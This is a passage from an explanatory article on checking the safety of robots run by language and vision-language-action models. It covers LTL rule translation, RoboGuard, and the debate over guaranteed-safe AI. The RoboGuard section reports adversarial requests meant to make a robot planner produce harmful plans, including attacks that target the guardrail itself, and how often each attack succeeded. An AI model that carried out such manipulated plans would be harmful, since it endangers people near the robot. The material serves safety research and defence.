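People can also move faster than the assumed limit. The Munich studies take their speeds from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which doesn't cover running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). A worker who trips over a cable and falls towards the arm might reach it before it has stopped.

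A verified stop covers the arm but not what it carries. If BERT 2 had this shield, its arm could stop as verified while its gripper dropped the table leg on someone's foot. The current ISO 13855 does not cover ejected materials, mechanical failures or falls due to gravity (ISO, 2024). Where contact is allowed, stopping isn't always enough, because an arm that has stopped with someone's hand underneath may keep pressing on it. SARA shield limits only the initial impact and relies on a separate program to release the pressure.

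The industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household, healthcare and public service robots, so many of the robots in the earlier cases would fall outside it, including the Care-O-bot and the robot that guides hospital patients. Engineers could use the same calculations for these robots, but children, visitors and people who fall would make the underlying assumptions harder to justify.

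The guarantee also doesn't make the arm useful. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that robots that only avoid contact may stop or retreat so often that working together becomes impossible. An arm that is safe by these rules can still be unpleasant to work with. With accurate tracking, it may keep moving about 20 centimetres from a person, provided it can stop in time. The worker sees the arm coming closer but can't see that its ability to stop has been verified, and may reasonably decide to work somewhere else.

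## Robots run by language and vision-language-action models

The shield around the robot arm prevents dangerous collisions whichever network chooses the arm's targets, but it has no rule about which task the arm should do. People increasingly give robots tasks in ordinary language, such as "clean up the kitchen". *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes two ways of handling such requests. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request into small steps and left the movements to other software. A year later, Google made RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), by training a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A VLA turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

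Google's current robots combine the two. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model that talks to people and works out the steps, and a VLA that moves the body. Together they can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. According to Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model can hand over to any VLA. A proof about the planner would therefore need a contract for a VLA that has not been chosen yet. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra does not need a VLA, because it specifies the gripper's exact positions itself. But Williams reports that it pauses for seconds before each movement and is far too large to run on board a robot.

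### Two billion weights or fifty billion

The VLAs of late 2026 vary widely in size. NEO-VLA is at the small end, according to the Chinese news report *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (凤凰网, 2026). A startup's model, covered in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026), is at the large end. π0.7, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), which anyone can download, are between them.

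| Network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Largest network in the verification competition's vision transformer set | 76,000 |
| Largest network of any kind in the competition | 138 million |
| NEO-VLA, without the part that outputs movements | 2 billion |
| π0.7 | about 5 billion |
| FLUX 3 Action | 7 billion |
| The startup's model | 50 billion |

π0.7 is about 36 times as large as the largest network in the competition. That network is an image classifier of an older design, however, and π0.7 is a transformer. The competition has a set of problems about two small vision transformers, and π0.7 is about 66,000 times as large as the larger one. (Some image generators in the competition also use transformers and have at least 500,000 weights.) The two small transformers aren't good at their own task either. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers made them shallow and narrow so that tools could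 cope with them, and that they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed bounds for a synthetic network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights. The weights take up 4 gigabytes, but computing the bounds required nearly 27 gigabytes of memory. Splitting the calculation between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed, but it also loosened the bounds on networks with several layers, in one case by more than 700 units. A second way of splitting saved less memory but left the bounds unchanged. They used it to complete a proof about an image classifier from the competition, which had only a few million weights.

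### What would "clean" mean?

Even a tool that could analyse five billion weights would need a property to prove. The designers of ACAS Xu had a table of correct advisories, and Boeing could specify that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of a line. Ai and colleagues, by contrast, tested π0.7 with open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. A robot told to clear a kitchen table has to decide whether a half-full glass is clutter and whether a child's drawing is rubbish, and two people in the same house might disagree about both.

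A set of labels is the closest thing π0.7 has to a general specification. People scored the training recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, so an operator can ask for a quality of 5 and no mistakes in the instruction. The labels help the network learn from bad demonstrations without copying them, but a 5 reflects only the scorer's opinion of the recording.

Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition introduced a format for properties that involve several networks at once, which would suit a robot with a separate planner and VLA. But an engineer using this format would still have to define, in numbers, which camera images show a clean table.

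The networks also change often. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, has let customers in a trial programme retrain its latest models on their own data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA small enough to run on the robot, and Parada reports that engineers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A proof about the original weights would not cover the retrained or adapted versions.

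Researchers have therefore turned to the smaller problem of checking a robot's plans against rules about what it must not do. People can list some of these rules for a kitchen robot, even though nobody can write down everything a good one should do. A plan produced by a language model is a short list of steps, so a program can check it against the rules without analysing the network.

### Rules in English, checks in logic

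Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early system of this kind. A person writes the rules in English, and a language model, GPT-4, translates them into temporal logic. One of their examples is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The translator first replaces the objects with placeholders ("Don't pick up A before putting B in C"), turns that into a formula, and then puts in objects from the robot's vocabulary:

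¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer)

In this published example, "fish" has become "salmon" and "fridge" has become "freezer". These changes are harmless if the kitchen has only one such appliance. In a kitchen with both, the robot would have to put the fish in the freezer before it could touch the pie.

The formula also requires the salmon to end up in the freezer even if the robot never touches the pie, because p U q means q must eventually happen. The English sentence doesn't require this. In other examples, Yang and colleagues use a weaker operator, W, which also keeps p true until q happens but doesn't require q to happen.

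A program combines all the formulas into one automaton and uses it to check each step that the language model proposes. If a step would break a rule, the program blocks it and sends back an explanation, and the language model tries again. The program also checks whether the plan is allowed to end. In one run, the robot had put a book on a shelf and was about to stop, but a rule required it to then put the mail on the office table, so the program prevented it from stopping until it had done so.

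The researchers tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. In one experiment the rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited four rooms, and in the other they also concerned objects:

| | Rooms: task completed | Rooms: no rule broken | Objects: task completed | Objects: no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
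| Rules included in its instructions | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Plans checked, formulas as translated | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Plans checked, formulas corrected by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The method guarantees the 100% in the last row if the formulas are right and the program knows the true state of every object. Here, the simulator supplied that state. In the third row, some mistranslated formulas let the robot break the intended rule, and others blocked good plans, so the robot completed only 76% of the tasks in the first experiment.

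Putting the rules in the language model's instructions worked less well as the number of rules grew. On a real Spot robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, a planner that had the rules only in its instructions broke at least one rule in every run with more than five. With the check and expert-corrected formulas, it broke none, even when there were ten rules. But the test covered only two tasks, and Yang and colleagues assumed no mechanical failures.

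The experts are hard to do without. One of the ten rules limited the robot to three visits to the hallway, and the formula for that rule mentions the hallway 13 times. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that experts find it easier to check such a formula than to write it, but most households have nobody who could do either.

### Soup for Grandma

An invented example shows the whole process. Someone tells a robot in the living room, "Heat the soup and take it to Grandma." The household also has a rule: "Turn off the stove before you leave the kitchen." A correct translation is

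□(stove_on → in_kitchen)

The language model proposes a plan, and the program works out what each step would change:

| Step | Stove | Robot | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Living room | Kept |
| 1. Go to the kitchen | Off | Kitchen | Kept |
| 2. Heat the soup on the stove | On | Kitchen | Kept |
| 3. Pick up the pot | On | Kitchen | Kept |
| 4. Take it to the living room | On | Living room | Broken |

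The program blocks step 4 and reports that the stove is still on. The language model then adds "turn off the stove" before step 3, and the new plan passes. However large the language model is, the check needs a model with only four states (stove on or off, robot in the kitchen or not), and the rule forbids one of them.

Now suppose the translator handles "before" as it did for the pie, this time with the weaker operator:

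in_kitchen W ¬stove_on

The formula requires the robot to stay in the kitchen until the stove is off. Because the stove is already off at the start, the formula is satisfied immediately and requires nothing afterwards, so the original plan passes even though the robot leaves the stove on. The same pattern does work for another of Yang and colleagues' rules, that the robot must turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book, because the coffee machine starts out off.

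Even with the correct formula and the repaired plan, the robot can leave a burner lit. It might turn the wrong knob, after which the camera software detects a knob in the "off" position and records that the stove is off. Every recorded state would then satisfy the formula, so the program would let the robot leave. Like the Care-O-bot's kitchen property, the formula constrains only what the robot records.

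The correct translation is also incomplete. If Grandma's daughter starts cooking while the robot is in the living room, the formula is false whatever the robot does. An engineer would have to limit the rule to burners the robot itself has lit, a condition the English sentence leaves out because a person would understand it without being told.

### Rules that depend on the map

A household could write a rule about its stove, but a robot that works in many buildings would need a different list for each one. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, starts from three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and the objects in them. A language model reads the map and turns the general rules into specific formulas. If the map shows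 a building site at region 4, for example, the rule about hazardous areas might become

□¬goto(region_4)

This language model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't prompt it to drop a rule. A second program checks the proposed plan against an automaton built from the formulas, then either accepts the plan unchanged or replaces it with the safety specification. Yang's system instead sends a failed plan back for another attempt, so the task may still be completed.

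Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly with requests designed to make the planner misbehave. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of these requests that led to an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%. In the hardest test, where the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the share was 5.2%. These requests represent a worst case. Even without RoboGuard, the planner went along with only 1.3% of requests that asked for the same harmful things directly. With RoboGuard on, the robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

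On a physical Jackal, the type of robot used in the simulated nuclear store, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests that had succeeded without it. If the requests were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

RoboGuard comes with a theorem that the second program always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas. The theorem is correct, and the unsafe plans that got through came from formulas that were missing or wrong. Some tests, for instance, required the language model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of the requests led to unsafe plans when the model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, compared with 12.8% when it didn't.

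RoboGuard depends on the map as much as on the translation. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot away from them. If the robot had misidentified the person as a coat stand, RoboGuard would have had no such rule to enforce. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that temporal logic may be the wrong language when safety depends on how the robot moves.

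### From the plan to the motors

A program that approves the command "pick up the pot" has no information about how the VLA will carry it out. The robot might hold the pot level, or it might spill hot soup on its own arm.

In π0.7, a high-level network or a person gives the VLA its next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door", and engineers could add a plan check at that point. The check would cover only the words, so the plan would still pass if the VLA opened the oven instead. Ai and colleagues write that earlier VLAs often struggled to carry out even instructions they had been trained on, so a correct plan gives only a weak guarantee of correct action.

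The robot's motion needs a different kind of check. A VLA typically outputs a short stretch of movement at a time, and the robot often carries out only the first part before the VLA produces a new one. A shield like the one around the Munich arm needs the next movement in advance, so it should work well with a VLA. The shield would keep the arm from hitting Grandma too hard, even with a 50-billion-weight VLA controlling the arm. But the shield's model doesn't include the soup, and a sudden stop could make the robot spill it on her.

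Google uses a learned model for part of this job. Parada reports that the planning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can detect nearby people and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests, among other things, whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Parada calls the model Google's safest for robots so far, based on benchmarks for obeying safety constraints and operating near people.

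A benchmark covers only the situations in it, unlike the arm's worst-case calculation. Even after 10,000 test scenes without a mistake, a robot that often meets people could still fail dangerously far more often than performance level d allows. A learned detector can still be valuable because it may recognise dangers that the arm's geometry leaves out, such as a child reaching for the pot. It makes more sense as an addition to a worst-case shield than as a replacement.

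Engineers could also monitor a VLA's internal activations, as Păsăreanu's group did with certain neurons in TaxiNet. They would probably have to monitor several layers. According to 凤凰网, NEO-VLA's developers found that geometry, visual appearance and the instruction most strongly affect the robot's movements at different depths in the network. A monitor that read only the final layer might miss the point where the network misjudged the pot's position.

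### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar pattern for AI systems in general. A world model describes what the system's actions would lead to, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't. RoboGuard's map, formulas and automaton are small versions of these three parts. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. He argues that the most serious dangers involve systems that nobody could model, or measure in their current state, accurately enough for strong guarantees. Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a wide range of outcomes and a monitor can switch to a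 safe fallback when observations stop fitting it.

This reply is more convincing for the robot arm, where an assumed top speed covers almost anything a person might do in half a second, than for the kitchen, where Dickson's argument is stronger because no comparable limit covers the ways a pot of soup can go wrong. The British research agency ARIA has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Of the three parts, the verifier has advanced most clearly, because AI can now write long proofs about software with little expert help. The other two still depend on solving problems that *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes as open in June 2026, including how to model unpredictable surroundings and components whose inner workings nobody can inspect.
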